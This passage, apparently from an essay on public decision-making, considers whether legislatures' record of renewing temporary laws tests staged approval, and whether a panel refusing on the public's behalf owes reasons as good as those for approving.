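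The history of temporary laws could show whether staged approval works. Researchers could count how often legislatures let a measure lapse after a bad report and how often they renewed it anyway. If they nearly always renewed it, a fresh vote on clause B would offer little protection.

Neither kind of evidence can show whether a panel may refuse on the public's behalf as freely as a patient refuses for himself. Someone who thinks that nobody may impose unfamiliar values on a country without its agreement will probably accept the panel's refusal, however poorly informed it is. But if the panel's job is seen as making good decisions for the public, it will be expected to give reasons for refusing that are as good as those for approving.
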